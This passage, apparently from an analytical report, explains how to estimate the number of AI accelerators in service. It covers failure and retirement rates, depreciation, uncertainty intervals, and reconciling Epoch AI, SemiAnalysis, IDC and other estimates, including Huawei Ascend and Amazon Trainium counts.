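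*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 855 days of error logs from a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs, including A100s and H100s. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. Most serious errors required a reset or reboot. Engineers replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows, which substitute for faulty ones. The H100s had only recently arrived and ran at about 20% utilization, so the study provides little evidence of how they age under heavy use.

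*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) examined 18 weeks of failures in a production system that answers users' requests and found that most left the GPUs intact. The study counted GPUs as intact only if the service resumed on the same GPUs and the server reported no serious memory or reset error that week, so it probably undercounts the failures that left GPUs intact.

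*Leto* cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as A100s, possibly because they had more memory. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. Repaired hardware normally goes back into service, so these rates are much more useful for estimating downtime than the installed stock. Treating every failure as permanent would imply that IBM loses between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware every year.

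Evidence about long service lives is mostly anecdotal. The blogger Sean Goedecke points to Summit, Titan's successor, which had more than 27,000 Nvidia V100s and ran from 2018 to 2024. He found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set. He also quotes an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lost fewer than 20% of its GPUs in six years. A 20% loss over that time corresponds to a constant hazard of 3.7% a year.

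Given the evidence, a permanent failure rate of 1–4% a year is a reasonable working assumption for chips in their first few years. The range is a judgment, because interruptions and repairs are much better documented than scrapped chips.

### Depreciation and Burry's criticism

Company accounts contain a different kind of lifespan. Depreciation spreads the cost of a server over the years that its owner expects to use it. The table shows the lives that five large buyers assumed in 2025, according to their financial filings:

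| Company | Assumed server life in 2025 | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 years for some servers, 6 for others | From 4 to 5 in 2022 and to 6 in 2024, then back to 5 for some in 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | From 4 to 6 in 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | From 4 to 6 in 2022 |
| Meta | 5.5 years | From 5 to 5.5 in 2025 |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | From 5 to 6 in 2023 |

Assuming a longer server life raises reported profit without changing how many chips are running. A company that spends $60 billion on servers records $20 billion of depreciation a year if it assumes they last three years, but $10 billion if it assumes six. In 2025, Meta lengthened its assumed server life while Amazon shortened its own, citing the faster pace of AI development as a reason. Amazon had also retired some servers ahead of schedule in late 2024. Those retirements are more direct evidence about physical chips,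 although Amazon reported them as a dollar amount that also covered networking equipment.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. He argued that Nvidia chips have a product cycle of two to three years and that companies should not assume they last much longer. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

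Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that customers' four-to-six-year schedules reflected actual use, and that A100s from 2020 were still running at high utilization. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that its A100s were all booked, and that when one customer's contract for H100s ended, CoreWeave re-rented them at 95% of the original price. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last. But Burry's answer to Nvidia, that a chip can be in use without being profitable, supports keeping old chips in the count, because an unprofitable chip that is running is still part of the installed stock.

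Resale prices need the same caution, because a lower price may only mean that a buyer can get a better chip for the same money. Epoch AI assumed in early 2025 that GPU prices fall by 30% a year, based on anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release.

### When an owner removes a working chip

An owner with spare power has little reason to switch off an old chip. An A100 is rated at 400 watts, or about 0.8 kilowatts with the server, cooling and other overhead, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it costs about 8 cents an hour to power. It has about 12% of a B200's rated computing power. If rents were proportional to computing power, the 2026 price of $6.01 an hour for a B200 would imply about $0.72 for an A100, nine times its electricity cost.

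If power is scarce, the owner could use the A100's 0.8 kilowatts to run a third of a B200 instead. That third would earn $2.00 an hour, which is $1.28 more than the A100, or $11,200 more over a year of continuous rental. It would cost perhaps $18,000, including its share of the server, so the replacement would pay for itself in about 20 months. The power shortages described in the previous section may therefore speed up the retirement of A100s, even though rising rents make old chips more valuable.

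Replacing H100s is harder to justify. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) finds that a GB200 cluster delivers 1.9 times the throughput of an H100 cluster in the same power budget. Each GB200 has 2.4 times the performance of an H100, so the owner has to buy about 0.8 GB200s for every H100 removed and gains the output of only 0.9 H100s. At a site with spare power, the same purchase would add the output of 1.9 H100s.

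A removed chip may also go to another data center. A count based on original sales should still include it, but a count that adds up data centers could include it twice, at both the old site and the new one. Epoch AI estimated that if GPUs were resold after three years, second-hand chips would make up less than a twelfth of cumulative Nvidia computing power.

### How growth hides retirement

Most chips are new, so retirement has had little effect on the total so far. The growth formula from the previous section, with *g* as the annual growth in cumulative shipments, also gives the share that is more than *a* years old:

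*share older than a years = g^(−a)*

| Annual growth in cumulative shipments | Over 3 years old | Over 4 years old | Over 5 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (all AI computing power since 2022) | 2.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2.3-fold (Nvidia computing power, 2019 to early 2025) | 8.2% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| 2.1-fold (number of chips) | 10.8% | 5.1% | 2.4% |

If Burry is right about the product cycle and owners scrap every chip at three years, cumulative computing power would fall by only 2.8%, assuming it grows 3.3-fold a year. Scrapping every chip at two years would remove 9% of the computing power, but 23% of the chips if their number grows 2.1-fold a year.

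Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that Nvidia's Volta chips, which include the V100, provided 95% of Nvidia's installed computing power in the third quarter of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. Their combined computing power had fallen by only about a quarter from its peak, so nearly all of the decline in their share came from newer chips being added. Scrapping every remaining Volta chip at the end of 2024 would have lowered Nvidia's total by 2%.

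### Epoch AI's earlier deduction

In that early-2025 estimate, Epoch AI did subtract the estimated computing power of failed Nvidia GPUs from each quarter's cumulative total. It assumed that GPU lifespans were normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

The five-year mean lifespan was roughly the geometric mean of the nine years calculated from Llama 3 failures and the 2.9 years between failures on Titan. Epoch AI acknowledged that the failures in both cases might not have been permanent and called both numbers lower bounds on lifespan. The deduction was therefore probably too large. In Epoch AI's tests of other values, a three-year mean lowered its rounded total from 4 million to 3 million H100-equivalents, and a nine-year mean left it at 4 million.

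Epoch AI's current database doesn't subtract failed or retired chips, partly because many chips from 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. However, an estimate of how many chips are running should include a small deduction for them.

About 16.5 million of the roughly 20 million accelerators in Epoch AI's database were powered on at the end of 2025, by the previous section's estimate. Their average age was about 1.3 years, so a permanent failure rate of 1–4% a year removes 200,000 to 900,000 of them. A 2% rate removes about 430,000 and leaves 16.1 million.

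This estimate should not include a separate deduction for chips more than four years old. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the other designers, so the total never included those chips. Subtracting 5.1% for them would wrongly remove about a million chips from the count.

### When growth no longer hides retirement

Annual growth in new capacity has slowed from about 6-fold in 2023 to 2.5-fold since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. These rates describe new sales, so an estimator should calculate the age of the stock from the full shipment history instead of putting the latest rate into the formula.

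If sales stopped growing, old chips would make up a much larger share of the total within a few years. Suppose cumulative computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, and annual shipments then stay at the last year's level. After four years, 26% of all the computing power ever shipped would be more than four years old, compared with 0.8% while growth continued. For chips growing 2.1-fold a year, the share would rise from 5% to 32%. Whether chips are assumed to last four years or six would then substantially change the estimate of the installed stock.

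Retirement already matters for narrower counts. In a count of A100s, growth in Blackwell sales doesn't offset the loss of retired A100s. Retirement also matters when counting the chips of a university or country that bought most of them several years ago and has added few since.

A defect in a recent generation could also outweigh the effect of growth. In the shipment series above, the newest chips make up 53% of all units and 70% of the computing power. If owners had to remove half of them, as happened with Titan's GPUs, and could not get replacements, the stock would lose 27% of its chips and 35% of its computing power.

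## Building and testing the uncertainty range

The estimate of 16.1 million accelerators running at the end of 2025 depends on prices, product shares, delays and failure rates, and any of these could be wrong. A 90% interval shows how far off the total might be. If estimators judge their uncertainty well, about nine in ten of their 90% intervals will contain the true value.

### Five kinds of error

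The examples in the table come from Epoch AI's assumptions. The last column divides the high end of each range by the low end.

| Kind of error | Example | Range | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | Hardware's share of Nvidia's compute revenue | 95–99% | 1.04 |
| Product mix | MI325X's share of AMD's Instinct revenue, second quarter of 2025 | 15–40% | 2.7 |
| Price | B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 1.27 |
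| Attribution to a customer | Meta's share of most AMD accelerators, 2025 | 30–60% | 2.0 |
| Scope | Computing power from designers left out of the count | 0–10% of the world total | 1.11 |

Errors in reported figures are usually small, but rounding matters when the figure itself is small. OpenAI's disclosures of its computing capacity appear to be rounded to 0.1 gigawatts, so Epoch AI allows for an error of up to 50 megawatts in either direction. That is less than 3% of the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but 25% of the 0.2 gigawatts it had two years earlier.

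A wide range for one model's share doesn't make the total equally uncertain, because revenue taken from one model is assigned to another. Similarly, an error in Meta's share of AMD chips changes the estimate of who owns them but not the world total. An error in Google's share of Broadcom's revenue does change the TPU total, because the total is calculated from that share alone.

Leaving out a chip designer can only make the count too low. Varying the prices of the included chips does not account for the missing ones, so the estimator should state this scope error separately.

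### Why price errors are log-normal

Errors in price estimates tend to be proportional to the price. An analyst who doesn't know what discount a large buyer got might be wrong by 20%, whether the chip costs $5,000 or $50,000. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a normal bell curve, fits this kind of error.

AMD's MI325X, for example, has a price range of $10,000–20,000. The log-normal distribution for this price has a median of about $14,100, which is 1.41 times the low end, and the high end is 1.41 times the median. Unlike a wide normal distribution, which can produce negative prices, a log-normal distribution is always positive. Dividing a fixed revenue by a log-normal price also gives a log-normal chip count, so the median count is the revenue divided by the median price.

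Epoch AI switched its AMD and TPU prices to log-normal distributions because chips' performance per dollar changes exponentially over time. For AMD, the switch also meant that the ends of a price range were no longer hard limits, as they are in a uniform distribution. A log-normal distribution fitted to a 90% interval puts one price in ten outside the range.

### Monte Carlo simulation, step by step

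A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. The number of Blackwells that Nvidia sold in the quarter ended October 25, 2026 makes a simple example. The assumptions used earlier put Blackwell revenue between $50.2 billion and $63.2 billion, and revenue per chip between $33,000 and $49,000. Treating both ranges as 90% intervals, the steps are:

1. Draw a revenue and a price at random from their distributions, such as $55 billion and $44,000.
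2. Divide to get a count, in this case 1.25 million chips.
3. Repeat with new draws. Revenue of $60 billion and a price of $37,500 would give 1.6 million.
4. After 10,000 repetitions, sort the counts from lowest to highest.
5. Read off the 500th and the 9,500th. These are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the range between them is the 90% interval.

With only two independent log-normal inputs, the estimator can get the same answer by hand. The width of each range in logarithms is the natural logarithm of its high end divided by its low end, and independent widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

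*revenue: ln(63.2 ÷ 50.2) = 0.23*

*price: ln(49,000 ÷ 33,000) = 0.40*

*count: √(0.23² + 0.40²) = 0.46*

The median count is $56.3 billion divided by $40,200, or 1.40 million. Half the combined width is 0.23, which corresponds to a factor of 1.26, so the 90% interval runs from 1.11 million to 1.76 million. The earlier table gave a wider range, 1.02 million to 1.92 million, because it paired the worst ends of both input ranges. Both inputs are unlikely to be that far off at once.

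Price contributes 0.40² ÷ 0.46², or about 75%, of the squared width. Knowing the revenue exactly would only reduce the ratio of the interval's high end to its low end from 1.58 to 1.48. Halving the logarithmic width of the price range would reduce it to 1.36, so an estimator with limited time should focus on prices.

Simulation is necessary when the calculation involves more than multiplying and dividing the inputs. For example, the shares of different TPU models have to add up to 100%, so Epoch AI rescales them after each draw. Its estimate of OpenAI's computing power also allows for a 10% chance that the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other building systems, so in about one draw in ten the simulation divides the figure by about 1.1 to 1.7. The result is a lopsided interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents around a median of 1.74 million.

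### Errors that repeat every quarter

Suppose an estimator counts 1 million chips in each of four quarters, and each count could be off by 200,000, or 20%. If the counts are off because the price used is wrong in the same direction every quarter, the errors add up to 800,000. The total of 4 million is then also uncertain by 20%, and adding more quarters would not reduce that percentage.

If the four errors are independent, they tend to partly cancel, and they combine to √4 × 200,000, or 400,000, which is 10% of the total. With sixteen independent quarters, the error would fall to 5% of the total.

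Most real cases are in between. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and a correlation of 1 means that they always move together. For *n* equal quarters with correlation *r* between each pair:

*error in total (%) = error in one quarter (%) × √((1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n)*

With a correlation of 0.5, the four-quarter error is about 16%. However many quarters the estimator adds, it never falls below 14%.

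Epoch AI explains most of its uncertainty modeling in its public code, but its written methods state some correlations. It assumes a correlation of 0.5 between its figures for Anthropic's cloud spending in 2024 and 2025. It prices the B300 at 10–20% above the B200 and assumes no correlation between that premium and the B200's price. Combining the two ranges on a log scale gives $37,600–48,600, which matches Epoch AI's rounded range of $38,000–49,000.

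The resulting B200 and B300 prices are still closely correlated (about 0.94 in logarithms) because one is calculated from the other. Drawing each price independently from its published range would remove this correlation and make the Blackwell total look more certain than it is.

The intervals in Epoch AI's data from January 2026 also suggest that its code treats errors in adjacent quarters as fully correlated. The B200 count for October 2025 comes from a single Nvidia fiscal quarter, and its high end is 1.36 times its low end. The count for July to September combines parts of two fiscal quarters. Its ratio would be about 1.26 if the errors were independent, but it is also 1.36. The code either uses the same error in both fiscal quarters or adds up the ends of their intervals, which has the same effect.

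### Published ranges and the judgment behind them

Epoch AI says most of its intervals span about a factor of two, but the span varies by chip in the January 2026 data. All the figures below are for the third quarter of 2025.

| Chip | Median | 90% interval | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 347,000 | 298,000–404,000 | 1.4 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 | 3.3 |
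| AMD MI325X | 20,000 | 8,000–36,000 | 4.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 150,000 | 125,000–175,000 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 575,000 | None | |

The B200 and the Ascend 910C have equally narrow intervals, but Epoch AI calculates only the B200's from revenue, using Nvidia's figures. It calls the Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue model for those chips. The low ends of the 910C's intervals for the four quarters of 2025 add up to 500,000 chips, yet Bloomberg reported about 300,000 and the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000. Epoch AI had reasons to prefer SemiAnalysis's higher and more detailed estimate, but the interval allows for almost no error in that estimate.

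Judgment also matters when there is a revenue model. One example is the "somewhat unprincipled" widening of the B200's price range from $35,000–40,000 to $33,000–42,000. Epoch AI wrote that the original range would be reasonable as a middle-50% interval, which has a 50% chance of containing the true price. In a log-normal distribution, the 90% interval is about 2.4 times as wide on a log scale, which gives $31,800–44,000. By Epoch AI's own reasoning, the widened range is therefore still too narrow.

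An interval can also be too narrow because the simulation holds an uncertain assumption fixed. Epoch AI estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave added between 237,000 and 258,000 GPUs in 2025. The simulation varies Nvidia's sales, the deployment delay and the power used by each Blackwell, but in every run CoreWeave buys the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. If CoreWeave had installed only Blackwells, half of them B300s, its 490 megawatts of new capacity would have powered about 226,000 GPUs, which is below the interval.

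### Testing a range against a disclosure

The best way to test a range is to check it against a figure that the estimator didn't use to build it. The estimator saves a dated copy of the estimate and its range, waits for a company to disclose the true figure, and checks whether the range contains it. The estimate and the disclosed figure have to cover the same chips, dates and regions.

Over many tests, about one in ten 90% intervals should miss. If the intervals were right, three or more misses in ten independent tests would occur only 7% of the time, so that result would be a strong sign of overconfidence. Having no misses is less informative, since it would occur 35% of the time. Ten disclosures that all depend on the same price assumption provide much less evidence than ten independent tests.

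Huang's unit figures allow a partial test. The table shows totals of Epoch AI's quarterly intervals through October 2025, first assuming that the errors always move together and then assuming that they are independent.

| | Median | Shared errors | Independent errors | Huang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.31 million | 3.64–5.09 million | 4.06–4.55 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.17–2.97 million | 2.38–2.70 million | 3 million |

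Huang's Blackwell figure is just above even the wider interval. Rounding could explain this, although Epoch AI points out that the chief executive of a public company would be more likely to round down than up. Using $31,800–44,000 for the B200 and widening the B300's range to match would have raised the upper end to about 3.1 million and included his figure. If the errors are assumed to be independent, both of Huang's figures fall outside the intervals, which is further evidence that the errors are mostly shared.

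The Trainium2 estimate was a clearer miss. Epoch AI gave no interval, but it wrote in a data note that it was "relatively confident" that shipments had exceeded 2 million, and Amazon then announced 1.4 million. Two cases are too few to measure a miss rate, but both suggest that estimators should make their ranges wider than feels natural.

### When a disclosure becomes an input

The Hopper row is not a fair test, because Epoch AI raised its assumed prices to keep the count close to Huang's figure after fixing a bug that had made its code use the wrong prices.

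Before the correction, the model's close match with Huang's figure depended on prices that nobody had meant to use. A model with several uncertain inputs can produce the right total when its errors cancel out, so one matching total is weak evidence that each input is right.

Lowering the Hopper revenue could also have restored the match. The model attributes about $26 billion more revenue to Hopper than Huang did. If some of that revenue came from other products, such as L40s, the higher price compensates for attributing too much revenue to Hopper. The estimated number of Hopper chips would still be about right, but using the same price to count H200s sold to China in 2026 would give too low a number.

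The estimator can still use a disclosure to improve the model, as long as they no longer count it as a test. Keeping the old version and publishing the change, as Epoch AI did in its changelog, lets readers see which matches came before the adjustment and which came after.

### A range for the installed stock

The same arithmetic, applied first to the 20 million accelerators shipped, gives a rough interval for the 16.1 million running at the end of 2025. About half of those shipped were Nvidia's, and the shared-error intervals above suggest an error of about 17% for them, or 1.7 million chips. For the other half, 20%, or 2.0 million chips, is a reasonable assumption if the different designers' errors partly cancel. The combined error is √(1.7² + 2.0²), or 2.6 million, so shipments were between 17.4 million and 22.6 million.

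| Input | 90% interval | Width in logarithms | Share of squared width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 17.4–22.6 million | 0.26 | 64% |
| Share powered on (average delay of 2–5 months) | 73–88% | 0.19 | 34% |
| Share not permanently failed | 95–99% | 0.04 | 2% |

The combined width is 0.32, which gives a range of about 14 million to 19 million. Because the Blackwell and Trainium2 estimates both missed, 13 million to 20 million is safer. Neither range includes chips from the designers that Epoch AI leaves out. A new cumulative shipment figure from Nvidia or Google would narrow the range a lot, but better data on failures would barely narrow it.

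## Comparing independent estimates and explaining the gaps

Companies seldom disclose the totals needed to check an estimate, so estimators also compare their results with other analysts' figures. The estimates often differ by a factor of two or more, and much of the difference is usually due to analysts counting different things.

### A procedure for comparing two estimates

The first five steps make both figures describe the same chips. Only the last one looks for errors.

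1. Match the dates. One figure may be a running total and the other a year's sales, or one may be a forecast from before the year ended.
2. Match the scope, meaning the designers, chip models and countries included.
3. Match the physical unit, which could be a package, a die, a card or a server.
4. Match the stage, so that both figures cover chips made, chips shipped or chips running.
5. If one figure is in H100-equivalents, convert the other with the same ratios.
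6. Attribute the remaining gap to price, product mix or a customer's share of revenue.

Labels can be misleading in the third step. Air Street Press writes that its cluster tally counts Grace-Blackwell systems by "GPU dies", with one NVL72 rack equal to 72 GPUs. Such a rack has 72 packages and 144 dies, so the tally actually counts packages, and halving it to convert dies to packages would be a mistake. Estimates based on server shipments, which feed some models of data-center electricity demand, need a similar check of what counts as a server. A million AI servers hold 8 million accelerators if each has eight GPUs, but 4 million if each is a GB300 tray with four.

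In the last step, ratios are easier to work with because the inputs multiply. Suppose two analysts start from the $12.2 billion that Broadcom earned from XPUs in the quarter ended August 2, 2026. One assumes that TPUs made up 95% of it at $10,000 each, and gets 1.16 million chips. The other assumes 78% and $12,000, and gets 793,000. The first count is 1.46 times the second. The difference in share accounts for a factor of 1.22 and the difference in price for a factor of 1.20, so agreeing on the price would remove only about half of the gap.

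A single assumption can sometimes explain the whole gap between two estimates. For example, SemiAnalysis's and Epoch AI's counts of 3-nanometer wafers would match if the average wafer cost somewhat more than the $20,000 Epoch AI assumed.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative computing power at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that figure to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI later put the total at about 20 million.

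Most of the increase comes from the difference in dates. The January release probably covered sales only through the third quarter of 2025, since Nvidia's latest accounts at the time ended in October. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total at about 16 million at the end of that quarter and 20 million at the end of the year. Epoch AI also revised its TPU and Trainium2 estimates in early 2026, but in opposite directions.

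The end-of-2025 total is now out of date too. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an update to the sales data on November 24, 2026. A rough extrapolation from the 4 million H100-equivalents sold in the last quarter of 2025 puts the total at about 39 million by the end of September 2026 if quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, or 32 million if they stayed flat.

Epoch AI also estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents of the 2025 total were running if chips take one quarter to come online, and 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it reported installing chips "within weeks." Neither installation time includes the period between Nvidia's sale and delivery.

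Epoch AI's 16 million is measured in H100-equivalents, so it doesn't confirm the 16.1 million accelerators calculated in the earlier sections, which is a count of chips. Under the earlier delay assumptions, 74% of computing power is running, or 14.8 million H100-equivalents before subtracting failures. Both calculations use an average delay of about three months, so the gap between 14.8 million and 16 million comes mainly from different growth rates. The earlier calculation assumed 3.3-fold growth a year, while a rise from 16 million to 20 million in one quarter is about 2.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure is better here because it uses the actual sales history.

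Market research firms publish totals for particular countries or markets. According to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*, IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, including 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* puts AMD's total at roughly 160,000.

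IDC's Nvidia count must include more than H20s. At $11,400 each, 2.2 million H20s would have cost $25 billion, but Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including sales of gaming chips, was $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. IDC probably also counted cheaper cards, and perhaps some that reached China through other companies. Multiplying its count by an H20's computing power would therefore give the wrong total computing power.

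DIGITIMES forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025, just over half of IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES's narrower scope explains part of the gap, but IDC's counts for Huawei (812,000) and Cambricon (116,000) alone add up to more than 900,000. DIGITIMES must have excluded some of those chips or made a lower estimate for Huawei.

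DIGITIMES also expects Chinese companies to have about 13% of the world market. If that is a share of units, it implies world shipments of about 16 million accelerators in 2026. The latest quarterly estimates for Nvidia and Google's TPU come to about 11 million chips at an annual rate. Subtracting those and 2 million Chinese chips from the total leaves 3 million for Amazon, AMD and everyone else, which is plausible, if a little high.

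Other estimates each cover a single chip designer. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated Huawei's output from its supplies of dies and memory.

| Source | What it covers | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Shipped worldwide, probably to September 2025 | Over 15 million H100-equivalents | Revenue, prices, disclosures |
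| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Shipped worldwide by end of 2025 | About 20 million H100-equivalents | Same |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Running worldwide at end of 2025 | 12–16 million H100-equivalents | Same, with a delay |
| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Main Nvidia, AMD and Google chips made by end of 2024 | 9.6–13.1 million chips | Sum of published estimates |
| DIGITIMES | Shipped worldwide in 2026 (forecast) | About 16 million chips | Implied by its forecast for China |
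| IDC | Shipped in China in 2025 | About 4 million cards | Market research |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Huawei Ascends, 2025 | 805,000 chips | Dies and memory |
| Bernstein | Huawei Ascends, 2025 | 700,000 chips | Press reports of its estimate |
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | Huawei's production capacity, 2025 | At most 200,000 chips | Government assessment |
| Omdia | Amazon's own chips deployed in 2024 | 1.3 million chips | Market research |
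| Morgan Stanley, February 2025 | Trainium2 production in 2025 (forecast) | 1.1 million chips | Packaging allocations |
| Air Street Press, July 2026 | Nvidia GPUs running in known clusters | 622,000 GPUs | Sum of clusters |

### Huawei's output in 2025

Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the US Commerce Department, told a congressional hearing on June 12, 2025 that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Three months later, Patel and colleagues called that figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year (653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs).

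Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips, presenting an upper limit as an estimate. Kessler spoke of production capacity, while Patel and colleagues counted shipments, including chips with dies that TSMC had made earlier. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

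A count of dies shows that this could explain the difference in shipments. The 805,000 chips needed about 1.46 million dies, at one per 910B and two per 910C. Patel and colleagues put 2024 shipments at 507,000 chips. If about 50,000 of those were 910Cs, the 2024 shipments needed another 560,000 dies, bringing the two-year total to about 2.0 million. The stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies would have been enough even if Huawei had lost 30% of them in packaging, so it could have shipped 805,000 Ascends in 2025 without using any Chinese-made dies.

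The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also consistent with the higher figure. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. If a 910B needs half as many, two years of Ascend shipments used about 8 million stacks.

Estimates of how many accelerators Chinese factories could make still differ after accounting for scope. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, though many couldn't be finished until memory was available. That total is more than seven times the Commerce Department's upper estimate. The department enforces the export controls and had some reason to present them as effective, though Kessler also warned against taking comfort in the figure. SemiAnalysis published more of its reasoning, but its estimate depends on yields that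 outsiders can't observe.

For shipments, the evidence best supports a total of 700,000 to 800,000. IDC counted 812,000, and Bernstein estimated 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C. Bernstein's total is only 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but the difference in product mix widens the gap to 29% in computing power. If a 910B equals about 0.35 of an H100 and a 910C about 0.77, SemiAnalysis's estimate comes to 556,000 H100-equivalents and Bernstein's to 392,000.

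Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ mainly because of memory supply. Patel and colleagues expected that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would make fewer than 1 million Ascends, and that new Chinese memory would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to account for more than half of the 2.123 million Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates about 1.5 million, including 910Cs made with stockpiled memory.

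### Omdia's count of Amazon's chips

According to Epoch AI, Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Other evidence suggests that Amazon received only about 300,000 Trainium2s that year. Both figures could be right, because Omdia's also includes Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. In that case, Amazon deployed about 1 million of the older chips.

SemiAnalysis's production chart implies far fewer older chips. It puts 2024 production of Trainium1 and Inferentia at roughly 14% of Trainium2 production over 2024 and 2025. Applying that share to Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s gives about 200,000 older chips. The table converts both estimates into computing power, counting a Trainium2 as two-thirds of an H100 and an older chip as 30% of a Trainium2.

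| Amazon's chips in 2024 | From SemiAnalysis's chart | From Omdia's total |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Trainium1 and Inferentia | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Total chips | 500,000 | 1,300,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 240,000 | 400,000 |

Omdia's estimate has 2.6 times as many chips as the other one, but only 1.7 times as much computing power. The difference in computing power, 160,000 H100-equivalents, is less than 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. Resolving the discrepancy is therefore necessary for counting Amazon's chips but not for estimating the world's computing power.

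Amazon's later disclosure makes it unlikely that Omdia instead assumed many more Trainium2s. If all 800,000 extra chips had been Trainium2s, Amazon would have received 1.1 million of its 1.4 million before 2025, leaving 300,000 for the year when it opened the huge Project Rainier sites and, according to SemiAnalysis, made four times as many Trainium2s as in 2024. Omdia may also have included chips that Amazon installed before 2024. Without Omdia's breakdown, the earlier range of 200,000 to 1 million older chips is still reasonable, though the lower half is somewhat more likely because SemiAnalysis's chart separates the generations.

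### Comparing the total with known clusters

Adding up individual clusters avoids assumptions about prices, but it misses most chips. Pilz and colleagues found about 1.2 million chips in confirmed, operating AI supercomputers as of March 2025, which is 9% to 13% of published production estimates of 9.6 million to 13.1 million. After also comparing their data with companies' holdings and China's total computing power, they estimated that their dataset covers 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity.

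The coverage was very uneven. It included roughly a fifth to a third of all H100s and H200s, 18% of AMD's MI300s and less than 4% of Google's TPUs. It also included 43% of the H100s attributed to Meta, 5% of Google's and none of Apple's. Nvidia and AMD benefit from publicity about customers' clusters, while a company that uses its own chips has little reason to describe more than a few large sites. Some Chinese owners may also keep quiet to avoid attention from US regulators.

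Air Street Press's newer tally finds fewer chips, although the world had many more by then:

| Chips | Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | Air Street Press, July 2026 | Estimated shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 234,000 | 41,208 | 1.5–3 million |
| Hopper | 830,000 | 460,904 | 4 million outside China by October 2025 |
| Blackwell | None listed | 120,152 | About 5.7 million by April 2026 |

Pilz and colleagues made estimates when an announcement was vague, such as "thousands" of GPUs, while Air Street Press doesn't assign numbers to cloud services whose owners don't disclose any. The lower numbers therefore don't mean that owners scrapped half of their Hoppers. Air Street Press's tally includes only about 2% of the Blackwells shipped, or less than 8% if we add the 308,640 it lists as being installed.

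Cluster sums are therefore a poor measure of growth. The Chinese systems in Pilz and colleagues' data had 3.5 times as much computing power at the end of 2024 as a year earlier, while IDC's total for China grew to only 1.7 times its earlier level. Much of the apparent growth came from the data's coverage doubling from 10% to 20%.

A cluster sum can confirm a minimum and show where some chips are, but dividing it by its coverage doesn't provide a second estimate of the total if the coverage was calculated from production estimates. For example, dividing Pilz and colleagues' 1.2 million chips by 9–13% gives back the production estimates used to calculate that coverage.

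### How independent the estimates are

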